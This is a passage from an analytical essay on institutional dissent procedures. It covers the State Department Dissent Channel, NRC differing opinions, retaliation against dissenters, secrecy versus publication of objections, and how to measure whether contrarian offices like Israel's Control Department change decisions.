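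The State Department could therefore investigate the factual part of a dissent and leave the rest to the secretary or the president. In the case of Blood's telegram, a panel could have examined his reports of killings in East Pakistan and judged how likely the province was to become independent. Nixon would still have had to decide whether stopping the killings was worth risking his relations with Pakistan and his plans for China.

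Such a panel would have to work much faster than the six months the NRC used to allow, and its members would need access to closely guarded intelligence. It might have changed nothing in 1971, because Nixon could have accepted all its findings and kept his policy. But his officials would have found it harder to defend that policy by casting doubt on Blood's reports.

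## Protecting dissenters' careers

After Archer Blood criticized US policy on East Pakistan in 1971, the Nixon administration pressed for his recall to Washington. His colleagues could see that penalty and guess the reason. A dissenter may have more to fear from a penalty nobody notices, such as losing a good posting to another applicant.

The State Department (1998) promised to strictly enforce Dissent Channel users' freedom from reprisal and to discipline anyone who retaliated. Its current rules also let embassy staff submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". A ban on retaliation may deter crude reprisals, but it is hard to enforce against a manager who retaliates discreetly.

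### Penalties that nobody can prove

The Foreign Service dismisses officers who are not promoted within a set time. Promotion can depend on earlier assignments, and POGO reports that officers describe the competition for those assignments as opaque and subjective. A manager who resents an officer's dissent can choose another qualified applicant, and may sincerely believe that applicant will fit in better.

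Suppose an officer normally has a 25 percent chance of getting each post she applies for, and a reputation as a troublemaker cuts that to 10 percent. She would then be rejected 90 percent of the time instead of 75 percent, so a single rejection is only 1.2 times as likely if someone is punishing her. Even five rejections in a row are only about 2.5 times as likely, if the decisions are independent. She can therefore lose more than half her chance at each post and still have very little evidence to show a grievance board.

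Joseph Cassidy, who used the Dissent Channel over Iraq, advised a colleague against using it unless the matter was "the issue of her career". He thought people could easily portray a repeat user as disloyal or unmanageable.

### Volunteers and official critics

Volunteers choose to dissent, so colleagues can question their motives. Jonathan Addleton, a former ambassador who used the channel in 2012, told POGO that cynical coworkers may suspect a dissenter of grandstanding.

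Official critics are less open to that suspicion, but they may annoy someone with every paper, while a volunteer may dissent once in a career. They can also still suffer for being blunter than the job strictly requires. But the institution knows in advance who its official critics are, so it can protect their ratings and next posts before they start work, which it can't do for volunteers.

People can still dispute the limits of a formal role. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) describes a dispute involving John Reinertson, the elected chairman of the State Department's Open Forum, whose duties included monitoring the Dissent Channel. Reinertson thought the draft reply to a dissent from Poland was inadequate and said so in a memo to the secretary of state. The policy planning chief's assistant complained that Reinertson had bypassed the chief and commented on policy. Reinertson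 could at least cite regulations that he read as giving him direct access to the secretary.

### Retaliation in Australia and Ireland

Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne, got into trouble for doing his ordinary job. In July 1976 he told the US ambassador's staff that Communists did not control Australia's trade unions, and his colleagues disagreed. The embassy held his annual report for more than a month in early 1977, then sent it to Washington with a note calling it "tendentious". It also wrote a rival report.

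When Purcell found that the embassy would not forward his reporting, he began sending it through the Dissent Channel, filing as many as a dozen messages that year. In the spring he received the lowest performance rating of his career. A new ambassador, Philip Alston, asked for Purcell's transfer after meeting him once. Purcell retired early at the end of 1977.

In November 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board found that Purcell had used the channel properly and that his superiors had penalized him for it. His rating officer had given three examples of poor judgment, but an expert witness considered all three good judgment and thought the officer had misunderstood Australian labour relations. The board removed the poor ratings from Purcell's file, but by then he had left. It would not put reprimands in the files of Alston or his predecessor because neither was a career officer with a performance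 file. According to POGO, Alston remained ambassador for about three more years.

Purcell won partly because his superiors had put their criticism in writing. If they had given him an average rating and quietly advised other embassies not to take him, the expert would have had no examples to check.

In 1994 two officials at the US embassy in Dublin used the channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Provisional Irish Republican Army, which had not yet disarmed. The ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, supported the visa, and the department's inspector general later confirmed that she had retaliated against both officials. Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, formally reprimanded her, but she kept her job and the department never published the inspector general's report. POGO cites a newspaper account of the case from March 1996.

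Alston and Smith were both political appointees. A reprimand can do lasting damage to a career diplomat who needs another promotion, but it matters much less to an ambassador who doesn't. The threat of discipline therefore did the least to deter the people with the most power over the dissenters.

Some dissenters suffer no lasting harm. Thomas Boyatt lost his job as head of the Cyprus office within days of dissenting from Henry Kissinger's policy there in 1974, but later became an ambassador. He credits the "old boy network" with saving his career. Bethany Milton, the main author of the 2017 dissent against the travel ban, told POGO that she never felt retaliation, though she believes one other person did. The inspector general did not substantiate formal complaints made in 2014 and 2015, but retaliation is so hard to prove that those two results are weak evidence of how often it happens.

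### What surveys of nuclear regulators can show

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published far more about perceived reprisal than the State Department has. Its enforcement office compiled many of the surveys on the subject in a study, which the agency released with redactions in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Some surveys covered all employees, and others covered only people who had filed a dissent.

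| Survey | People asked | Result | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Users of the non-concurrence process, cases closed 2007–2013 | 75% reported a worse performance rating | Redacted |
| 2013 | Filers of differing professional opinions, cases closed 2005–2013 | Some reported reassignment, exclusion or worse ratings | Apparently nine |
| 2015 | All employees | 68% could raise any concern without fear of retaliation | Most of the workforce |
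| 2016 | Filers of differing professional opinions, cases closed 2014–2016 | 100% reported negative consequences | Redacted, possibly one |
| 2017 | All employees | 69% could raise concerns without fear of negative consequences | Most of the workforce |

In the 2013 survey of non-concurrence users, 63 percent also felt excluded from work and 25 percent thought they had missed promotions, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). As few as eight respondents could produce these percentages, but so could some much larger groups.

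The 2016 figure of 100 percent is even less certain. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, used an unredacted page from a confidential source to estimate the number of respondents. The 2013 results for differing professional opinions included 11 and 22 percent, which suggests nine respondents. In 2016 every result was either 100 or 0 percent, so the results could have come from one person. Lochbaum, who then worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, says more than one dissenter privately told him they had reported negative consequences in the survey.

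The surveys of dissenters were voluntary and measured what people believed had happened to them. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and those who feared another reprisal may have been less likely to. A dissenter could also blame their dissent for a poor rating that had an unrelated cause.

The agency's inspector general tried to check this in 2010. Auditors confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings soon after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish a direct link. This is stronger evidence than the surveys because the auditors checked the ratings themselves. But ratings also fall for people who haven't dissented, and the study doesn't compare the two groups.

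Few people complained formally. When the enforcement office asked other offices for figures, it found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years, and couldn't learn how they had ended. The office suggested that employees might expect disbelief, inaction or further retaliation if they complained. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that dissent is safe.

The surveys of all employees avoid the problem of tiny groups. The share who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, with little change after 2009. In 2015 about 15 percent said they would not use the dissent procedures, and 82 percent of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. The agency has usually considered it a possible reason for a nuclear plant's managers to act when at least 20 percent of workers report fear of retaliation, and by that standard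 the agency's own results also deserved attention.

The NRC may not be unusual. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, reported that most employees who had disclosed wrongdoing or filed a grievance believed they had suffered for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) surveyed the agency's roughly 2,800 employees again in February 2020. But general surveys mostly measure the expectations of people who have never filed a dissent. To learn what happens to dissenters, the agency could compare their ratings and promotions over several years with those of similar colleagues.

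### Anonymity makes dissenters harder to question

A manager can't easily punish an unknown dissenter. The NRC has let employees file a differing professional opinion through a surrogate, who carries questions and answers between the dissenter and the review panel. Under NASA's safety reporting system, employees mail their reports to a contractor, who removes identifying details before sending them to safety officials. Investigators may not try to learn the writer's identity, and anyone who learns it by accident must leave the case. People had used the system at least 808 times by 2020.

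The drawback of using a surrogate is that investigators can't question the dissenter directly. Suppose an anonymous engineer warns that two valves failed early, and the panel wants to know whether they were of an older design. The surrogate has to pass on the question, and the answer may prompt more. In person, the engineer could answer them all in ten minutes and might notice that the panel had misunderstood the problem. Relaying questions would also be hard to fit into the NRC's new, shorter deadlines.

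Anonymity often fails in a small office. Few people besides Purcell could have written detailed reports about Australian strikes, so removing his name would have done little to protect him.

Anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove. Under the test the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses for discrimination complaints, an employee must offer facts suggesting that whoever penalized them knew they had dissented. A manager who correctly guesses who wrote an anonymous dissent can deny having known.

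### Who investigates a reprisal

An outside investigator can examine ratings and emails that a dissenter never sees. But the NRC's inspector general may decline to investigate a complaint and refer it to the managers the employee accuses. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who had filed three differing professional opinions, says managers left him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. He reported a refused travel request in 2016 as possible retaliation, but by his account the inspector general declined to investigate.

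The inspector general can also become a threat to dissenters. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, sent congressional offices a report on the danger a dam failure posed to a nuclear reactor. After his superiors complained, the inspector general referred him to the Justice Department for alleged computer fraud. The prosecutor declined the case, and Criscione kept his job.

The NRC planned a neutral process to investigate alleged retaliation against dissenters. In its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, the agency expected to choose an approach by June 2019. In February 2020, a spokesperson told POGO that the personnel office would lead the future process. That office may have helped make the disputed decisions, so an employee could reasonably doubt its neutrality. The NRC already uses outside contractors or the Postal Service to investigate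 formal discrimination complaints, and could have used them to investigate dissenters' retaliation claims too.

Investigating a claim of reprisal can distract from the original objection. Managers who have to defend their motives may become less willing to admit a technical mistake, and the dissenter may spend months collecting evidence about a performance rating instead of the technical problem. Separate investigators for the two disputes would help, although they would still need to interview many of the same people.

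Some nuclear companies try to prevent reprisals. In 2004 the owners of the Salem and Hope Creek plants told the NRC that they had set up a board to review proposed discipline, promotions and transfers for signs of retaliation. Such a board can stop a retaliatory transfer before it harms anyone, but its members must know who has raised concerns, so more people learn the names. Because the board reviews proposed actions, it may also miss cases where a manager never offers a dissenter an invitation or training course.

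### Gaps in the law, and new rules in 2025 and 2026

It isn't always clear whether an employee has made a protected disclosure or disagreed about policy. POGO gives the example of an Energy Department employee who objects to ending a programme for detecting nuclear explosions. The objection might count as reporting a danger to the public or only as a policy dispute.

Even the NRC has been unsure which laws protect its staff. In 2015 it taught employees that they had whistleblower protection under the Energy Reorganization Act, a law on nuclear safety. In 2017 it removed this from the training because the legal position was unsettled.

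POGO wants Congress to protect dissent channels explicitly, so that the Merit Systems Protection Board could enforce the ban on retaliation. At present, an agency may be free to do nothing even after its inspector general confirms a reprisal. But a law that protected only warnings of danger would give careful dissenters a reason to exaggerate. An engineer who thinks an inspection rule is slightly too lax might call it a serious hazard to qualify for protection. Protecting honest disagreement as well would remove that incentive.

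In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, which makes it easier to dismiss career civil servants whose work influences policy. These are the people most likely to have informed objections to a policy, and a manager who can dismiss them has less need to punish them by denying them a posting.

The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), a chapter of the department's manual revised that September, exempts Dissent Channel messages from the advance review that employees need before they publish personal views on foreign policy. The exemption lets employees object through the channel without a supervisor's clearance, but it does not protect their next rating or assignment. For articles that do go through review, approval does not protect the writer from discipline.

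### Awards and the next assignment

An award can show colleagues that an institution values dissent, especially if the institution itself gives the award. The best-known dissent awards for US diplomats come from their union, the American Foreign Service Association. Allen "Tex" Harris, whose human rights reporting from Argentina had angered his ambassador, won one of them in 1984. By then he had received very poor ratings and had not been promoted since that posting. By contrast, managers at NASA's Engineering and Technology Directorate give its highest award, with a cash prize, to employees who dissent to protect engineering integrity.

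Awards can't replace a lost promotion, and they can distort dissent if judges favour people whom events have proved right, or objections that make a good story. An engineer who raises a reasonable doubt that tests later dispel has also helped, but is unlikely to win an award.

A more direct remedy is to take decisions about a volunteer's next rating and assignment away from the managers they criticized. This could begin when the volunteer submits the dissent and last for the next two rating periods. A reviewer from another bureau would compare the new rating with earlier ones, ask for examples to support any decline, and sit on the panel that fills the volunteer's next post.

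Such a review would have helped Purcell, whose rating officer was defending the embassy's side of the dispute. But the reviewer would know less about the dissenter's daily work, and some employees might file a weak dissent to escape a manager they disliked. The agency could discourage such filings by reviewing the rating without guaranteeing a good one. The review would also add little to the inquiry into the dissent itself, because the panel could still question the dissenter openly and at length.

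## Secret and published dissent

Secrecy can also protect dissenters, because outsiders can't attack someone whose name they never learn. When the State Department created the Dissent Channel in 1971, William Macomber, a senior official there, called the right to dissent very important but added, "we want to keep it in the house". According to POGO, officials at first required dissenters to classify their messages top secret. The NRC, by contrast, has let employees ask it to publish their dissents.

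People who favour secrecy argue that dissenters write more frankly when they don't expect publication. Chas Freeman, a former ambassador to Saudi Arabia, said that people sometimes "won't write the truth if they are afraid it will come out". Leaders can also accept a private objection without publicly admitting they were wrong. The argument about frankness holds only if dissenters fear the public more than they fear their superiors, who will read the message anyway, and the one about saving face only if leaders who could change course quietly sometimes do.

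People who favour publishing dissent argue that a leader will think harder about an objection that voters may one day read. Publication also lets outsiders check whether officials still take objections seriously. This argument assumes that some outsiders can recognize a good objection and care enough to act on it. It also assumes that an embarrassed leader will deal with the objection instead of attacking its author.

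### Boyatt's memo on Cyprus

In July 1974 Greece's military rulers overthrew the president of Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Thomas Boyatt, who ran the State Department's Cyprus office, had warned that a coup would bring an invasion. On 9 August he sent Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a dissent memo about the US government's handling of the crisis.

A House committee chaired by Otis Pike demanded the memo in October 1975. Kissinger refused in a letter held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Intelligence* (1975), a file on the committee's subpoenas. He wrote that even a classified release would be a short step from public exploitation of a junior officer's views. He also predicted that sincere critics would abandon the channel, while people who wanted to fight a policy by other means would start using it. This argument is strong because publicity can change who dissents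 as well as what they write. Kissinger offered to testify himself and to give the committee a summary of all the contrary advice he had received, without naming the people who gave it.

Boyatt did not want this protection. In a statement published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *On Dissent in Foreign Policy* (2023), he recalls swearing when he heard Kissinger's claim that releasing the memo would expose Boyatt to retribution. He knew that any retribution would come from the State Department. Kissinger had read the memo and removed him from the Cyprus office more than a year before the committee asked for the memo, so keeping it from Congress could not protect Boyatt from Kissinger.

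However, Boyatt chose not to give the memo to Congress or the press himself. He told POGO that bypassing his managers would have turned them against his dissent and later ones. He also wrote that the decision had "haunted" him.

The committee accepted a compromise by eight votes to five, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). The department would blend the memo with other documents, and someone acceptable to both sides would swear that the memo's full text was included. Boyatt says the staff cut his memo into pieces and mixed them with "other drivel" to disguise it. The blending made his argument harder to follow but did not hide his authorship, since the committee's resolution named him.

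The State Department's *Critique of the Substantive Handling of the Cyprus Crisis* (1974) contains both the memo and the reply. The department released them after the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, sued for dissent records in 2017. Boyatt argued that strong American warnings to the Greek ruler, Dimitrios Ioannides, would have prevented the coup, though he admitted he could not prove it. Samuel Lewis of the Policy Planning Staff took four months to reply but addressed the argument. He conceded that Ioannides might have backed down, but thought the United States might instead have been caught between an enraged Turkey and a more entrenched Greek junta.

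Lewis's reply to Boyatt's memo shows that officials could at least give reasons for their caution, and people who read both documents can judge whether those reasons were good. A reader of the memo alone might conclude that Kissinger had ignored an obvious solution.

Secrecy also kept a useful correction from the public. Boyatt wrote that the CIA was telling reporters it had foreseen the coup, although its summary on the day of the coup included a report that Ioannides had decided not to intervene. Kissinger publicly called the memo "prescient" and said it had not received the attention it deserved, but this was almost 30 years after the crisis, when the admission could do him little harm.

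### Leaked dissents on Syria and the travel ban

In 2016, 51 diplomats used the Dissent Channel to propose a different policy on Syria's civil war, and the message leaked. John Kerry still met with some of them, which suggests that a leak does not always prevent a serious hearing. But press reports suggested that Kerry already sympathized with their argument. A secretary who disagreed might have been less willing to meet them after the leak.

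Over a few days in early 2017, about 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent message against President Trump's first ban on travellers from several Muslim-majority countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that gathering signatures online made the message hard to keep confidential. After it leaked, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the dissenters "should either get with the program or they can go". Several senators wrote that this remark seemed "intended as a veiled threat".

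Publicity embarrassed the administration, but Spicer responded by questioning whether the dissenters belonged in their jobs. The message also worked partly as a petition. A secretary of state can assess an argument written by one good author, but the fact that 1,000 employees object matters most to people outside the State Department.

Keeping the message out of the newspapers would not have hidden its signers from the officials who ran the channel, so it would have done little for a diplomat who feared those officials. The National Security Archive's *Presidential Records Act Case Draws Attention to White House’s Disappearing Messaging Apps* (2018) warned that officials in charge of the channel probably had access to dissenters' names. The department's inspector general later found that Brian Hook, who oversaw the channel during Trump's first year, had removed a career employee from her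 job for political reasons. Hook denies doing anything improper.

A leak can also give the public only one side of a dispute. Team B's report leaked and became a political weapon. People could follow its attack on the CIA about 30 years before they could see the letter sent out with the official estimate.

### Congress and the Kabul cable

On 13 July 2021, 23 State Department officials sent a Dissent Channel cable warning that the Taliban might soon take over Afghanistan. The department replied on 20 July, and Kabul fell on 15 August, according to Amu TV. The press learned of the cable in August. According to Dawn's *US diplomats sent cable in mid-July warning of potential swift Taliban takeover*, a department spokesman said officials had used the dissenters' views in their planning.

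Salman Ahmed, who headed the Policy Planning Staff, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2023) that his staff had hardly worked on Afghanistan before the cable came. Soon afterwards, he said, they began studying what a Taliban takeover would mean for diplomatic recognition and counterterrorism. If his account is right, a secret objection changed what some officials were working on, although the takeover was only a month away and they were planning for its consequences.

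Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed the cable in March 2023. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, feared a "chilling effect" on future dissenters and offered briefings and a summary instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Accommodation and Contempt of Congress* (2023) describes how the department gave way after McCaul scheduled committee action to hold Blinken in contempt. On 23 May McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, read the cable and the reply in private, with the signers' names covered.

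Six days later McCaul (2023) wrote to Blinken that the department's one-page summary had failed to convey the urgency of the warnings. He did not object to keeping the names hidden. He argued that if officials became less candid, it would be because leaders had ignored the warnings, not because Congress had read them. In June the department agreed to let the whole committee see both documents.

McCaul called the department's response to the cable "grossly inadequate". He was a political opponent of the administration, while Ahmed and the spokesman were defending their own department. The public could not judge between them because the text was still classified. Kissinger's warning about exploitation was partly right, since McCaul and another Republican, Darrell Issa, soon described the cable's contents in public. But the signers' names stayed covered, so Congress could use their objection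 without publicly identifying them.

Blinken's fear of a chilling effect was reasonable, but nobody outside the department could test it. A sharp fall in dissents after May 2023 would have been some evidence for it, but POGO found in 2020 that the department did not publish how many it received.

### Four things an institution can publish

An institution can decide separately whether to publish the objection, the reply, the author's name and yearly statistics.

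| Published | What outsiders can learn | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | Whether the critic turned out to be right | Critics may start writing for the public |
| Reply | Whether officials answered the argument | Officials may admit less in writing |
| Author's name | How well the author knew the subject | Reprisals, or pressure from politicians and the press |
| Yearly statistics | Whether people still use the procedure and how long replies take | Detailed figures may identify someone |

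Publishing the reply to a dissent can show that the process has become a ritual, which the dissent alone would not show. In 1974 an officer at the US embassy in Honduras complained of "blatantly illegal" requests from Congress, such as smuggling gemstones in a diplomatic pouch and having embassy staff find female company for visiting members. The State Department replied that its guidance on congressional travel was "adequate", according to History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed*. Read together, the two messages show that the department addressed little of the complaint.

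In January 2021, State Department employees used the Dissent Channel to ask the department to denounce the riot at the US Capitol. The public knew about the dissent, but ten months later the department had not disclosed whether it had kept its promise to answer, according to the National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice, as POGO described it in 2020, addressed several of these problems. After a case closed, the employee could ask the agency to publish the dissent and the managers' response, with or without the employee's name. Managers reviewed the file and decided what to withhold. The agency also published how often employees used the process and how cases ended.

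The prospect of publication did not stop NRC employees from dissenting. They filed a little over three differing professional opinions a year from 2010 to 2018, not counting objections to drafts. Per employee, that is at least twice the rate of the Dissent Channel, though the comparison is rough because the two agencies' disputes and procedures differ greatly. Employees also chose whether their opinions were published, so the NRC's experience is weak evidence of what would happen if an agency published every dissent.

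Letting employees choose whether to release their files protects dissenters but gives outsiders an unrepresentative sample. Employees who feel badly treated may be the most eager to publish, or they may be too frightened to ask. Outsiders therefore need statistics on all the cases as well as the released files. None of Kissinger's arguments applies to a yearly count of cases.

### Delayed release and access for legislators

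A 2016 law stopped US agencies from withholding records more than 25 years old just because they show internal deliberations. An officer who dissents at 35 would be 60 by then, and the leaders involved would probably have left. The wait removes most of the danger to the author, but it means a procedure could have no effect on decisions for 25 years before outsiders could prove it. Release is also not automatic. The Archive had to sue, and POGO found that the department published nothing more in the two years after it released its first batch of old dissents in March 2018.

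The long wait also makes it hard to check whether leaders change course when they can do so quietly. In The Foreign Service Journal (2023), Berndt and Holzer write that recent dissents have led to new policies and changes to existing ones, but the messages are still classified. Ahmed's account gives their claim some support, but without the files, outsiders can't tell whether the channel is working.

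Legislators can check much sooner, and they can punish a department that refuses to cooperate. But they have interests of their own. Pike, a Democrat, and McCaul, a Republican, were each investigating the other party's administration, and both asked for a dissent only after a disaster. When one party controls both Congress and the White House, perhaps nobody will ask. Some dissents may also embarrass legislators, as the Honduras cable would have.

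Regular access would be better than a fight over one famous memo. Each year, a committee's senior members from both parties could read all the objections and replies, with the writers' names removed. They should see the original texts, because the blended 1975 memo and the 2023 summary were poor substitutes.

For technical disputes, the NRC's experience supports publishing the objection and the reply together soon after the decision, if the author agrees. The author should decide whether to be named. Foreign policy dissents may need a longer delay because they can reveal intelligence or weaken a negotiating position. But the department could still publish yearly statistics without delay and release most files well before 25 years have passed, perhaps five years after a new president takes office.

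Some authors would still be competing for promotions when the files are released, so they should be able to ask for a longer wait. Leaders should not have the same right, because they would be most tempted to delay files that show they ignored a good objection. For the same reason, someone outside the office that wrote the reply should decide which passages are too sensitive to release.

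## Measuring whether a contrarian office changes decisions

Yearly statistics can show how often people use a dissent procedure, but not whether it changes decisions, because nobody can observe what leaders would have decided without it. Institutions therefore rely on figures that are easier to collect, and each can make a useless office look good or a useful one look bad.

### Counting dissents

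The State Department's Dissent Channel has averaged almost nine messages a year, but its use fell sharply in the early 1980s. Bird counted 28 messages in 1977, five in 1983 and three by November 1984. Alfred Atherton, the director general of the Foreign Service, thought the decline might be a sign of success, because diplomats could argue in meetings and policy papers instead. John Reinertson, who had chaired the Open Forum, blamed fear. Michael Armacost, the under secretary for political affairs, said he didn't know whether the cause was orthodoxy or fear. Thirty-six years later, POGO heard similar competing explanations for the low use of dissent channels.

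A leader who welcomes dissent can raise the number of messages by making employees feel safer using the channel, or lower it by giving them less need to. Bird attributes the record number in 1977 to the Carter administration's encouragement. But Arthur Purcell, whose embassy would not forward his reports from Melbourne, may have written more than a third of that year's messages, even by The Foreign Service Journal's higher count of 33. By contrast, the 2017 dissent against the travel ban had about 1,000 signers and counts as one message.

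An anonymous survey could help show whether employees rarely use the channel because they are afraid or because they are content. The department could ask a random sample of employees whether they had seriously disagreed with a policy in the past year, whom they had told, and why they had or hadn't used the channel. Five messages a year would be reassuring if most of those who disagreed had argued with their ambassador, but alarming if most had told nobody.

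### Acceptance, revisions and satisfaction

Bird lists several dissents from earlier years, of which only one changed policy. In that case, a diplomat in Panama warned that the Pan-American Highway was so dangerous for American travellers that it needed warning signs, and the signs went up. The share of objections that leaders accept depends heavily on what the critics ask for, so an office could raise that share by recommending more small changes, such as road signs, and challenging fewer major decisions, such as wars.

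An office can also score low even when its objections nearly succeed. Under Carter, junior diplomats at the US mission to the United Nations opposed a vote to seat the delegation of the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's murderous former rulers. Their message persuaded the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, until the department's Asia bureau argued him out of it. The policy stayed the same, but the diplomats had clearly received a real hearing through the channel.

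Counting revisions to a draft would pick up smaller effects, but analysts revise their work for many reasons. In June 2011 Israel's Research Division thought the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would probably not survive the uprising, while the Control Department thought he would. Even and colleagues report that a year later the division listed five scenarios, including his survival, and gave no probabilities. This was closer to the Control Department's view, but Assad had also held on for another year, so the criticism may not have caused the change. Counting revisions would also miss mistakes that analysts corrected before the critic saw the draft.

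Satisfaction is perhaps the least reliable measure. Senior officials loved the CIA Red Cell's papers, and according to James Thomson, George Ball's objections to the Vietnam War left everyone involved with a clear conscience. Neither reaction shows that a decision changed.

### Being proved right

Even and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong test for the Control Department. They point out that if the department forecast better than the Research Division, Israel should replace the division with it. They see its job as drawing attention to exceptions and warning of serious failures, and think it has to be right only a few times to justify its small cost.

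The dispute over Syria shows how hard it can be to say who was right. The department argued in March 2011 that Syrians' fear of chaos and sectarian conflict would let Assad keep power. He was still in power when the book came out in 2023, although Even and colleagues concede that the department's reasons were not all correct, and Russia and Iran had intervened to help him. The division had forecast that a different government, dominated by Sunni Muslims, would probably emerge in the medium to long term. Assad fell in December 2024, and a Sunni-led government replaced him. Which forecast looks right depends on when you check, and neither set a date, as Even and colleagues describe them.

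A critic's record may also be a poor guide to the next case. The major who suggested in 2006 that Syria was building a reactor had earlier thought the signs of an active nuclear programme were strong enough in Iraq but not in Libya, and he was wrong about both. A manager who ranked critics by past accuracy would have had good reason to ignore him.

A warning can prevent the event that would have proved it right. If Israel had reinforced the Gaza border in September 2023 and Hamas had called off its attack, the head of the Control Department might have looked like an alarmist.

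### Competition as the standard

The department's historians would instead judge it by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret evidence. According to INSS, they expect this competition to improve the analysts' work and clarify their assumptions. In the case of Syria, Even and colleagues think it probably doesn't matter whether the department correctly predicted Assad's survival, because the department created tension around the right question.

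Any office would probably pass such a test, since any critical paper creates some tension with the view it criticizes. Even and colleagues also write that the department's arguments could have served as a good basis for debate, but that might be true whether or not anyone read them.

The test becomes falsifiable if someone decides in advance what counts as competition. For example, the analysts might have to answer the objection in writing and say what evidence would change their minds, or somebody outside the critic's office might take up the argument. On Lebanon, the department partly passes, because Aman's leaders debated its counter-papers. But there is no record of a response to the paper it wrote in mid-May 2000, days before the withdrawal, and its critics' papers on Hezbollah's missiles and on Egypt also received no written answer.

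By that standard, the department often failed, usually because the other side didn't compete. Even and colleagues conclude that critical thinking had little power to change intelligence assessments or army policy in the cases they describe.

Competition is meant to improve the institution's assessments, but analysts could argue fiercely with a critic every week and forecast no better than before. If the historians are right that competition improves research, assessments that a critic challenged should turn out more accurate than similar ones that went unchallenged. Accuracy is therefore still worth measuring, but in the institution's final forecasts rather than the critic's.

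### How much an objection tells a leader

A critic can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Suppose an intelligence agency writes 100 assessments, of which five are seriously wrong. Its contrarian office objects to 60 percent of the wrong ones and 30 percent of the sound ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Seriously wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects | 3 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
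| Office does not object | 2 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The office raises about 32 objections and is right in three of them. A director who sees so many fail may stop reading them. But an assessment the office objects to has a 9.5 percent chance of being seriously wrong, compared with 2.9 percent for one it doesn't object to. The office is twice as likely to object to a wrong assessment as to a sound one, so its objections help the director choose which assessments to check.

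Now suppose the office has to object every time. It objects to all five wrong assessments and all 95 sound ones, so the chance that an assessment is wrong is 5 percent both before and after the objection. The director learns nothing from the fact that the office objected and can learn only from the content of its argument.

The content of a critic's objections can help a great deal if the arguments vary in strength. Suppose 5 of 100 assessments are wrong, and the office must object to all 100 but can make a strong case against 60 percent of the wrong ones and only 10 percent of the sound ones. On average, it would make 12.5 strong cases, and three of them, or 24 percent, would be right. A Promoter of the Faith who openly conceded well-proven virtues would have given the cardinals this kind of help.

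To estimate these rates, an agency has to check the assessments that drew no objection, not just the office's famous successes. It also needs many cases, because an office that objected to 30 percent of assessments at random would still have about a one in six chance of objecting to at least three of the five wrong ones.

### When a review is worth its cost

Somebody has to examine each objection, and that takes time. A review is worth its cost if

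*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the assessment is seriously wrong, *q* is the chance that a review corrects a wrong assessment, *L* is the loss from an uncorrected error, and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose each review takes ten staff-days, and reviews correct half of the errors they examine. Reviewing the 31.5 assessments that drew an objection would take 315 staff-days and correct 1.5 errors, or 210 staff-days per error corrected. That is well worth the time if the error might lead to a war, but perhaps not if it concerns next year's harvest in a friendly country.

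Reviewing the other 68.5 assessments would take 685 staff-days and correct only one error. Compulsory review of everything therefore makes sense when a single mistake would be extremely serious, or when the critic chooses targets poorly. The Church could reasonably regard a mistaken canonization as that serious, since it doesn't expect to reverse one.

Reviews can also do harm by overturning sound assessments. In this example, if reviewers wrongly overturned one in 19 of the sound assessments they examined, they would introduce 1.5 errors, the same number they corrected. If the new errors were as harmful as the old ones, the agency would have spent 315 staff-days with no net benefit. The Control Department may cost little to run, as Even and colleagues say, but its budget would not show this kind of harm.

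### Saints before and after 1983

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the Catholic Church, which removed its official opponent in 1983 and kept canonizing saints. The number of saints then rose greatly. Exaudi, a Catholic news site, reports that John Paul II canonized 482 people and beatified 1,338, more than all his predecessors combined.

Most of these people were martyrs, whom the Church often approves in large groups. A papal academy's table lists 464 new saints up to October 2002, including 401 martyrs (Pontificia Accademia Cultorum Martyrum, *Pontificato di Giovanni Paolo II Decreti anni 1979-2002 Santi*, 2002). John Paul beatified 233 victims of the Spanish Civil War on one day in March 2001 (Office of Papal Liturgical Celebrations, *Beatifications by Pope John Paul II, 1979-2000*). Counting people therefore greatly overstates the number of separate decisions.

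The comparison is fairer without martyrs. The rates for John Paul II below come from the academy's table of saints and its companion, Pontificia Accademia Cultorum Martyrum's *Pontificato di Giovanni Paolo II Decreti anni 1979-2002 Beati e Martiri* (2002). They also exclude 24 martyrs of 1981 and 1982 whom the companion table does not mark as martyrs. The other rates come from *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints* (Barro and McCleary, 2017).

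| Period | Beatified per year | Canonized per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1922–78, Pius XI to Paul VI | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1979–82, John Paul II before the reform | About 6 | 0.8 |
| 1984–98, John Paul II | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| 1999–2002, John Paul II | 16.5 | 7.5 |
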